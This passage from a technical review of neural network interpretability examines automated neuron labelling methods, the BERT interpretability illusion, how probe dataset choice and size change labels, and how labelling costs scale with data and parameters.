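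3. **Label each cluster.** Show an explainer the 20 most strongly activating texts in the cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.

Ranking by average activation can help with common but weaker features. If each A adds 8 and each B adds 5, a text with two Bs and no As ranks above one with a single A. PRISM's clustering step is less tied to the neuron than Foote's, because it compares the general meaning of the texts instead of the information the neuron receives. If a neuron responded to commas in both recipes and court rulings, PRISM might put the recipes in one cluster and the rulings in another.

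PRISM found several themes for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having one meaning. The themes included quantities, time periods and indefinite articles. This may be another case where the number of meanings depends on how a feature is defined, since "a" and "one" are closely related.

To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each label and compared the neuron's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is what guessing would give. These are the averages for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

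| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| PRISM with one cluster | 0.75 |
| PRISM with five clusters, average of the labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM with five clusters, best label | 0.85 |
| PRISM with ten clusters, best label | 0.88 |
| PRISM with five clusters of random texts, best label | 0.68 |

PRISM's 0.85 is the best of five attempts, so comparing it with OpenAI's 0.64 exaggerates the improvement. Even labels for clusters of random texts reached 0.68 when Kopf and colleagues counted only the best of five. A fairer comparison uses PRISM's label for a single cluster, which scored 0.75. That is still higher than OpenAI's score, but the two methods used different explainers, and the margins of error overlap.

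The score is also closer to precision than to recall, so it doesn't test whether the labels cover everything the neuron responds to, which is the main reason for having several. A neuron with ten meanings could have five excellent labels and still respond to five things that none of them describe.

PRISM always produces five labels, even for a neuron with one meaning. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure polysemanticity by how similar the labels are, with a low average similarity indicating unrelated meanings. One GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.38, and people who wrote their own labels for it rated it 0.40 on a scale from unrelated to consistent. The scores and people's ratings generally agreed, though the test covered only eight neurons and learned features. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent change in polysemanticity from early to late layers across the models they studied. This contrasts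 with Gupta and Kumar's result for ResNet-50 and with the signs of superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found mainly in early layers. The networks and measures differ, so it's hard to know whether the results conflict.

The method in *NeuronScope* doesn't fix the number of labels in advance. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the top examples, listing every pattern it finds. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #", and a clustering program groups conditions with similar wording. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each group's label up to five times, producing eight candidates each time and using a simulator's scores to choose among them.

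Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in the four layers studied in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in the layers studied in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers come from the 200 neurons that activated most often in each layer, which may well respond to more things than most neurons do. Rewriting the labels raised their correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. But the main comparison is with the same labels before rewriting, so it doesn't show how much it helps to give a neuron several labels instead of one.

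Some of the meanings that *NeuronScope* counts separately are also closely related. For one neuron, Transluce's method produced a single label, which described the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope*'s method produced three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. They might describe the neuron better than one label would, but they don't show that it is polysemantic.

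### What sorting the examples cannot do

All these methods sort only the examples they retrieve, so they cannot recover a feature that the probe dataset lacks or the sampling rule leaves out. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM may miss rare patterns, and *NeuronScope* also depends on the quality and variety of its examples.

Random sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a neuron responds to one thing 50 times as often as another. A sample of twenty random activating examples would miss the rarer one about two thirds of the time, and a researcher would need about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A researcher who doesn't know the ratio can't know when to stop. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the top examples within parts of the data where the label shouldn't apply. For a supposed French neuron, that could mean searching only computer code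 or German text, so that strong French examples don't fill the top results and hide a different meaning.

Even with a complete list of a neuron's meanings, its activation may not show which one is present in a new text. If a neuron responds to A and B, an activation of 5 could be an ordinary response to B or an unusually weak response to A. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions among researchers, warns that automatic labelling of polysemantic neurons will produce polysemantic labels, which don't help much in explaining how a network works. If a later neuron receives input from ten neurons with five possible meanings each, the labels allow nearly ten million combinations.

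A neuron's input can help identify which of its meanings is active. In the example with weights (2, 1, 0), the neuron embedding is (8, 0, 0) for A and (0, 5, 0) for B, so a researcher could compare a new example's embedding with those of the known groups. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the network. It clusters a neuron's top examples much as Foote does, then replaces the neuron with several smaller units, one for each cluster. Each input weight goes to the unit or units whose examples depend on it most, or is divided equally if none stands out. The units' outputs always add up to the original neuron's weighted sum, so the network behaves exactly as before.

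In the image model DINOv2, a score for the similarity of each unit's top examples rose from 36 for the original neurons to 65 for the new units. A score for how well a single concept predicts activations across the whole dataset rose from 10 to 34. The second result matters more because it includes weaker activations that weren't used in the clustering. The new units add up exactly to the original neuron, but any division of the weights would do the same, so this isn't evidence that the method has found the right meanings.

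Bağcı and colleagues also used the units to change what a model wrote about a picture. They asked the model whether there was a cake, then suppressed the units that contributed most to the answer "yes". The caption then left out the cake and kept more of the picture's other contents than when they suppressed whole neurons. This suggests that the units separate some meanings that matter to the model's output. But the method takes its clusters from the top examples, so B would get no unit of its own if all of those examples were As.

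A researcher can examine a neuron's input to tell whether A or B activated it, but later layers in the original network receive only a single number from the neuron. An activation of 5 is the same whether A or B produced it, so any later calculation that treats the two differently must also use other neurons, as with the three whose sum identifies "social security".

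## Does the label change when the dataset changes or grows?

The same neuron can get a completely different label when a researcher runs a different probe dataset through the network. In the best-known example, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

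### The BERT interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues used four text datasets: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia text, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They summarized each sentence with the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for the marker token BERT adds to the start of every sentence. They call each number a neuron, although, unlike the activations of MLP neurons, these numbers don't come directly from an activation function.

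To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers put together sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two people read each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences, and noted any property that several sentences shared.

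| | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

A neuron's patterns often changed from one corpus to the next. The readers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average may come from fewer than 25 neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sets rather than neurons.

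Shi and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation puts them at roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. So top examples clearly contain more patterns than random sentences, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

There is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction, meaning a random mixture of its 768 numbers, for anything in particular. So if the top examples for random directions have a clear theme about as often as those for single neurons, a clear theme is not evidence that a neuron has a function of its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on the field's statistical weaknesses, lists the BERT result alongside other methods that can produce explanations even for random networks.

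The result doesn't show that neurons are meaningless. A random direction can partly line up with real features, and these 768 numbers were unlikely to be special because no activation function acts on each of them separately. In image networks, where an activation function does act on each neuron, Bau and colleagues found a clear difference between single neurons and random mixtures of neurons. The illusion may therefore be less severe for MLP neurons, but the BERT study didn't test them.

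### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences. A simple classifier could accurately identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 numbers. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore of a different kind in each corpus.

The researchers compared the top ten activations in every pair of corpora for every neuron. In 62% of cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other, so a reader who merged the two corpora and looked at the top ten would have seen one pattern and missed the other.

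The second cause is that BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers. If we picture the sentences as a cloud of points, similar ones, such as questions about songs, form clumps. Many of the ten points furthest in any direction will belong to one clump at the edge of the cloud, so those sentences share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with it.

To test this, the researchers compared two sets of distances: those among a direction's top sentences, and those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where readers had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both numbers are low given a maximum of 1, so clumping may be only part of the explanation.

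A few unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%.

The third cause is that annotators differ. One reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6, so some patterns may reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

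Oikarinen and colleagues think another reason is that the study looked only at inputs with high activations, and so measured only recall. To check precision for neuron 221, someone could run a few hundred ordinary sentences about songs through BERT and see whether the neuron's activations are unusually high.

Some directions keep part of their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would give practically none. Most trends found in one corpus therefore don't hold in all four. Those that do are gradual changes in the frequency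 of words such as "can" and "is", which a person reading ten top sentences would hardly notice.

### Sampling from the network's own training data

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. Nanda suggests another partial remedy, which is to take the top examples from the kind of data the network was trained on. Training shaped the neuron to be useful on that data, which is at least a reason to prefer it to other data.

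Nanda still considers the illusion a real problem, and suggests that it arises because several features contribute to the same neuron in different amounts. As an invented example, suppose questions about songs add 9 to neuron 221's activation, dates add 7 and pockets add 5. Each corpus contains only some of these features, and the strongest one present fills the list of top examples. Sampling from training data that contains all three would therefore give only the label "songs" and hide the other two meanings.

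BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of novels, so two of the three patterns for neuron 221 came from kinds of text it had seen in training. Combining the two sources in the right proportions would give a single list of top examples, but that list could easily leave out one of the patterns. This approach also requires access to the training data, which many companies don't publish.

### Two sets of labels for one image network

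Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in a network that classifies scenes. They labelled its neurons twice with Network Dissection, using two parts of the Broden dataset: ADE20K, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. In the second-to-last layer, 123 neurons got a label above the usual cutoff from both. For 69 of them, the two labels were very different. (This is the count in the appendix, which lists every neuron. The main text gives 60.)

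| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | television | 0.09 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the first two pairs similar and the other three very different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites this study as evidence that concept-based explanations are inconsistent.

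Neuron 239 could be polysemantic and respond to both pool tables and horses. To test this explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well each neuron matched both of its labels. Only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the cutoff of 0.04 for both concepts, so the researchers concluded that polysemantic neurons don't account for most of the label changes.

This check could miss a weaker second meaning. Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations in the dataset, so if pool tables activate the neuron more strongly than horses do, the horses can fall below the cutoff. It's also possible that neither label is right. If the right concept is missing from both datasets, the method may give the neuron a different close but wrong label in each.

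The pictures also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

Changing the dataset also affects which direction in a layer best detects a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find this direction, once with each dataset. For 32 common concepts, each direction detected the concept well on the dataset used to find it. But the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged below 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles on average.

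Ramaswamy and colleagues, like Nanda, advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's final layer and retrain that layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. If the probe dataset resembles the training data, the retrained network should agree with the original on most pictures. It agreed on 63.7% of pictures when the probe dataset was Pascal and 75.7% when it was ADE20K. For a bird classifier whose probe pictures came from the same source as its training pictures, agreement was 89.3%.

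### A better match or more pictures?

Oikarinen and Weng compare how much a probe dataset's size matters with how much its resemblance to the training data matters. They also ran their last-layer test of CLIP-Dissect on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In this test, the class names are the correct labels.

| Probe dataset | Approximate number of pictures | Correct labels |
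|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 63,000 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 113,000 | 95.4% |

CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet validation set are the same size, but the ImageNet set gave about twice as many correct labels. Its pictures are more like the training data, but they also show far more detail than CIFAR-100 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. Adding Broden to the ImageNet pictures more than doubled the size of the dataset but raised the share of correct labels by only 0.4 percentage points. There was little room for improvement by then, so extra pictures might still help more with neurons in earlier layers.

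A neuron can sometimes get the right label even when the dataset has no pictures of the concept it detects. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used it to name the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds and the correct species for 22 of 59 that detect birds. Some of the evidence came from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which both CLIP and the network being labeled represented as slightly similar to herons. CLIP-Dissect got most of these neurons wrong, but Network Dissection could not have labeled any of them correctly, because the IoU is always zero for a concept that appears in no picture.

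### The same features in four text corpora

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a team at ETH Zürich labelled the same features of two language models using four corpora: the Pile (a large mixture of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. They studied features learned by a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of features. They took 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens from each corpus.

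They measured whether features kept their relative scores from one corpus to another, on a scale where 1 means the differences between features are perfectly stable and values near 0 mean a feature's score in one corpus barely predicts its score in the next. The stability of simulation scores was 0.03 for Pythia-160M and 0.16 for the larger Apertus-8B. For detection scores, it was 0.15 and 0.41. The average score over all features changed much less, so someone who looked only at averages could miss the instability.

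Some of this instability may reflect real differences between corpora, since a feature for legal language will have better examples in some than in others. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections of text, and the ten features with the best simulation scores in one overlapped with the ten best in the other no more than expected by chance. Simulation scores were just as unstable when the team used only the Pile and drew a different ten of each feature's top 100 examples. So a change in score between two corpora doesn't necessarily mean the feature behaves differently in them.

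The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, at least by two automatic similarity measures. This looks much better than the BERT result, but such measures may rate any two short descriptions of text as similar. The experiment also included only features active in all four corpora. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that they worked inconsistently when moved from one dataset to another.

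With samples this small, some features had no examples. Of the 258 Pythia-160M features that were active in the Pile sample, only 190 were active in all four corpora. A larger sample would presumably have included examples of some of the others.

### How much data does a rare feature need?

Suppose a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of all tokens. If every token is an independent draw, the chance that *n* tokens all lack the feature is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

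1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3. So a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once requires about 3/*p* tokens. That is 3 million tokens for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, and 30 million for a feature ten times as rare.

One example is rarely enough for a label. To be 95% sure of finding at least ten examples, we need about 15.7/*p* tokens, which is nearly 16 million for the same feature.

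The 5% risk applies to each feature separately. If a network represents 100,000 features this rare, a dataset of 3 million tokens will miss about 5,000 of them. Reducing the expected number missed to one takes 11.5 million tokens. Covering many features of the same rarity is therefore much easier than covering rarer ones.

Public probe datasets differ widely in size. A Neuronpedia page for a feature of Gemma-2-9B and one for Llama-3.1-8B each list 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, from different corpora. A page for Gemma-3-12B lists 392,802 excerpts of 256 tokens, or about 100.6 million tokens. The table shows the chance of finding a feature at least once in datasets of these sizes, and in one of the samples from the ETH study.

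| Probe dataset | Tokens | Once in a million | Once in 10 million | Once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ETH sample | 320,000 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B page | 3.1 million | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-12B page | 100.6 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

For common features, the extra data makes little difference. The feature on the Gemma-3-12B page is active on 0.957% of tokens, which would be nearly a million tokens in a dataset of this size. OpenAI's o4-mini labeled it as responding to tokens whose number in the model's vocabulary is between about 4,900 and 5,000, regardless of their meaning. That would be a strange thing for a language model to represent, but if the label is wrong, the reason is not a shortage of examples.

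Even for rare features, labeling a neuron takes more than finding examples. A larger dataset takes more compute to process, and if the number of top examples stays fixed, they can still miss a neuron's second meaning.

### Why more of the same text may not help

The formula assumes independent tokens, but words in real text come in clusters. A name that appears once in a million tokens on average may appear 50 times in one article and nowhere else for the next 50 million tokens. To be 95% sure of including such an article, we would need about 150 million tokens of complete articles instead of 3 million. In general, if a feature occurs *k* times in each document that contains it, we need about 3*k*/*p* tokens rather than 3/*p*.

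Taking short excerpts from many different documents reduces this problem, because each excerpt can contain only a few of the repetitions. A dataset of 24,576 excerpts will usually cover more subjects than a few dozen books with the same total number of tokens. But if a neuron responds to the return of a character last mentioned 500 tokens ago, no 128-token excerpt can activate it for that reason, however many excerpts the dataset contains.

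More data from the same source also doesn't help if a feature never occurs there, because *p* is 0 and the chance of finding the feature stays at 0 for any *n*. Ten times as many Quora questions would probably still include very few scenes of someone taking a business card out of a pocket.

A small sample of the right kind of text can reveal a feature that a much larger mixed sample would miss. Suppose a feature occurs once in 10,000 tokens of computer code and never in other text. In a mixture with 1% code, it occurs once in a million tokens, so we need 3 million tokens to be 95% sure of finding it. If we sample only code, 30,000 tokens are enough, but we have to think of looking at code.

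### Experiments that change only the size

Very few experiments vary only the size of the probe dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) comes closest, with a mathematical analysis, simulations and a small test on a real network.

The analysis asks how far a label's score on *n* random inputs can be from its true score over all inputs of that kind. If the score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

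√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and the limit is about 1.36/√*n*, which is 0.136 for 100 pictures and 0.0136 for 10,000. Halving the limit takes four times as many pictures. Having many possible labels makes little difference. For the limit to hold for 1,000 labels at once, we divide δ by 1,000, which raises the limit for 10,000 pictures only to 0.023.

Rare concepts need much more data. When we estimate what share of the pictures showing a concept activate the neuron, only those pictures count towards *n*. If one picture in 1,000 shows the concept, a dataset of 10,000 contains about ten such pictures, and the limit on the error is 0.43, which is far too large to be useful. With a million pictures, the limit is 0.043. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error may well be smaller, but in simulations Yan and colleagues found that it also shrank roughly in proportion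 to one over the square root of the dataset's size.

For the test on a real network, Yan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet pictures. One neuron was labelled "merchandising" at one size, "slogan" at another and "signage" at the other two. Another was labelled "sculpture" at one size, "reptiles" at another and "python" at the other two. They judged that the labels became more accurate with more pictures, but they give no scores for this comparison and show only a few neurons, which isn't enough to tell how common such improvements are.

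The method also becomes more selective as the dataset grows. The version of CLIP-Dissect that Oikarinen and Weng describe uses only the 100 pictures with the highest activations, which is every picture in a dataset of 100 but only the top 0.2% in a dataset of 50,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out pictures that hardly activate the neuron, and it may not continue indefinitely.

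There seems to be even less evidence for language models. The top examples for Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron became more misleading with more data, but this is a single case. A proper test would label many neurons using increasingly large samples of one corpus, then score all the labels on the same separate text.

A researcher with only one dataset can still check whether it is large enough to give a stable label. Yan and colleagues draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again. They do this 100 times and count how often each label comes up. For ResNet-50, the most common label came up 79% of the time on average with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. For another image network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 28% and 54%. The network processes each picture only once, so in one test the 100 repetitions added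 about 30% to the running time.

If nearly every sample gives the same label, more pictures from the same source probably won't change it. But this check would not have revealed the problem with neuron 221, because every resample would still contain only Quora questions. The label could be the same in all 100 samples and still change when someone tests the neuron on text from a novel.

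## Does the cost grow with the data or with the number of parameters?

The cost of running a dataset through a network to find top examples grows with the size of the dataset and the network. Writing and scoring the labels is a separate cost, which grows with the number of neurons and hardly depends on the amount of data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a probe dataset of a billion tokens, writing and scoring the labels costs roughly 300 times as much as running the network.

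### The case for scaling with data

One pass through a dataset records the top examples for every neuron at once, so a researcher can read texts instead of tracing individual weights. Tracing them by hand would be hopeless for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which depends on parameters in all 47 earlier layers. Reading twenty texts takes no longer for a network with a hundred billion parameters than for one with a hundred million. Someone might therefore expect the cost to depend only on the data.

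In his research agenda *Sparsify* (2024), Lee Sharkey made a broader argument for starting with data. He thinks that networks are too large and messy for people to guess what their parts are. He would rather collect a lot of data about what a network does, look for structure in the data, and only then form hypotheses to test, as researchers in genetics often do. Networks suit this approach because it is easy to collect data from them. But Sharkey also argues in the agenda that neurons are the wrong parts to describe, because polysemantic neurons make the descriptions too long.

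Another argument is that a network can only have learned what its training data contained. One commenter on Sharkey's agenda suggested that researchers therefore only need to understand the network's behaviour on that data, and Sharkey roughly agreed. If this is right, the amount of data limits how much there is to find, however many parameters the network has.

I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because the parameters fixed by training determine what the network does with every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. A neuron could respond to full stops throughout the training data and also to some string of symbols that never occurred there. OpenAI similarly warns that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

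### What a pass through the dataset costs

For a network with *P* parameters and a dataset of *T* tokens, one pass takes about

operations ≈ 2 · *P* · *T*

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, so a billion tokens take 2 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the number of tokens doubles this, and so does doubling the number of parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter and token, so running a network once on its entire training set takes about a third as many operations as training it did.

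The formula leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. For GPT-2 XL, this adds about 5% when the texts are 1,024 tokens long, and the share grows in proportion to their length. The omission hardly matters for the short excerpts that most labelling methods use.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their modules, so a model can have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion per token, a pass takes about as much compute as in an ordinary model with 10 billion. But each neuron then processes only about a tenth of the tokens, if the model spreads them evenly. To give every neuron as many tokens as it would have in an ordinary model, the researcher needs ten times as much data, which raises the total compute to about that of an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters.

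A program that keeps only the top examples needs little storage, because the amount grows with the number of neurons times the number of examples kept for each. Keeping 20 examples for each sign of activation takes about 18 million entries for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, or 220 megabytes at 12 bytes per entry. Storing every activation for a billion tokens would take over 900 terabytes, even at two bytes each. However, a researcher who later wants to see weaker activations has to run the network again, unless the program also saved a sample of them.

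### How the number of neurons grows

The cost of labelling depends on the number of neurons, which we can estimate from the number of parameters. Call the length of the residual stream the network's width, *d*. A standard transformer has 4*d* neurons in each layer, and each neuron has *d* input weights and *d* output weights, which makes 8*d*² parameters. Attention adds about 4*d*². Each layer therefore has about 12*d*² parameters for its 4*d* neurons, or 3*d* parameters per neuron, so that

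number of neurons ≈ *P* / (3*d*)

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,600, so the formula predicts 312,500 neurons, slightly more than the actual 307,200. The estimate is too high because the parameter count includes the word embeddings, which don't belong to any layer.

Developers usually make larger networks wider as well as deeper, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Doubling both the width and the number of layers multiplies the number of parameters by eight but the number of neurons by only four. The two grow at the same rate only if developers add layers without changing the width.

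For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 650,000 neurons, well above the actual 458,752. This is partly because its neurons are gated, so each has three lists of weights and uses more parameters. The model has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only 1.5 times as many neurons.

### The price for Llama-3.1-8B

To convert operations into dollars, we can use the price of $1.79 per GPU hour that Choi and colleagues paid when they scored their labels ($5,174 for 2,891 hours on A100 GPUs). An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. If it reaches 40% of this in practice, running Llama-3.1-8B on a billion tokens takes about 36 GPU hours and costs $64.

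At about $0.046 per neuron, labeling all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,100. Choi and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens of text, so by the same estimate the pass through the dataset would have cost around $640, or 3% of what they spent on the labels.

The table applies these prices to GPT-2 XL and to a standard transformer with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is about the size of GPT-3.

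| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer the size of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 8 billion | 174 billion |
| Neurons | 307,200 | 458,752 | 4,718,592 |
| Operations for a billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cost of running a billion tokens | $12 | $64 | $1,400 |
| Cost of labels at $0.046 per neuron | $14,100 | $21,100 | $217,000 |

From the first column to the last, the number of parameters grows 116-fold and the number of neurons 15-fold. The labels for the two standard transformers might cost about half what the table shows, because the $0.046 price covers a label for each sign and most of their neurons need only one.

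Labels cost so much here mainly because Choi and colleagues made 25 attempts for each neuron and sign. In total, the explainer processed 50.8 billion tokens, about five times as many as the web text they searched for examples. If the cost is proportional to the number of attempts, a single attempt would have cost about $850 for the whole network, not much more than the pass through 10 billion tokens. That assumption seems fair, since they estimate that scoring only the best label for every neuron would take 116 GPU hours, and 25 times that is almost exactly the total they used.

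People are much slower. The expert in the same study needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, labelling one sign of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work, and the largest network in the table would take over 140 years.

### Which costs don't depend on the parameters?

The compute needed to label one neuron doesn't depend on how many parameters the network being studied has, because the explainer only reads a few short texts and writes a phrase. It also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset those texts come from, as long as the number of texts stays the same. The amount of data needed to find a feature of a given rarity doesn't depend on the number of parameters either, but running a larger network on that data takes more compute.

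The resources needed to label a whole network depend on how many parameters it has. The computation for the pass through the dataset grows in direct proportion to the parameters, and the number of labels grows with the number of neurons. Producing the labels takes the most resources, but this part grows more slowly than the parameters and hardly depends on the amount of data.

A researcher who needs only a few labels can avoid most of the labelling cost, but still has to pay for running the network over the whole dataset. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to preserve Llama's preference for the right singular or plural verb. Labelling those neurons would cost about $9 at Choi and colleagues' price, but finding their top examples in a billion tokens would cost up to $64. The network has to process every token even for one neuron, though it can stop at that neuron's layer. At $64,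 running the network costs more than the labelling if the researcher needs fewer than about 1,400 labels.

The pass also becomes the larger share of the computation if the probe dataset grows with the network. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-examines a study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They concluded that developers who double a model's size should also double its training tokens. Under that rule, doubling the parameters quadruples the computation needed to run a network on all of its training data.

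At 20 training tokens per parameter, a network the size of Llama-3.1-8B would be trained on 160 billion tokens, and running it on all of them would cost about $10,000, half as much as the labels. The largest network in the table would be trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and running it on those would cost about $4.8 million, 22 times as much as its labels. The cost of checking all the training data, on the view that it contains everything there is to find, would therefore grow with the square of the number of parameters.

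Labelling learned features instead of neurons also requires training a sparse autoencoder. The compute for that training grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles.

### Olah's argument from the number of possible inputs

The main obstacle may be the size of the input space rather than computing power. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, one of the founders of this kind of research, argues that no amount of data can cover what a network might do, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. People usually raise this problem, known as the curse of dimensionality, when discussing learning, since a network would seem to need an exponential amount of data to learn a function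 over such a large space. Olah points out that it is just as much a problem for someone who wants to understand the function afterwards.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens and about 10³⁰¹ of 64 tokens. A dataset of 10 billion tokens contains fewer than 10 billion 64-token excerpts. But the same 1.5 billion parameters determine what GPT-2 XL does with every possible text.

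For this reason, Olah thinks researchers should try to understand the parameters. He compares this to reverse engineering a program from its compiled version. Programmers study the code, which describes the program's behaviour without growing exponentially, rather than going through every possible input. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but operating systems are also very large, and people can often understand them eventually.

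Most of those 10³⁰¹ texts are gibberish, so we could consider only the realistic ones. Olah, who says he was once quite invested in this approach, accepts that realistic inputs have fewer dimensions but thinks they must still have a great many. For any photograph, one could imagine an arbitrary object coming into view from any side, and each possibility is another way for the picture to vary while remaining realistic.

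We can learn something about a neuron without checking every input, which Olah rightly says is impossible. Yan and colleagues' limit on the error in a label's estimated accuracy depends on the number of random pictures sampled, not on how many pictures are possible. For the same reason, the sample an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country. But the sample only helps us estimate average accuracy on inputs like those it contains. It gives us very little information about rare inputs, and none about kinds of input it leaves out.

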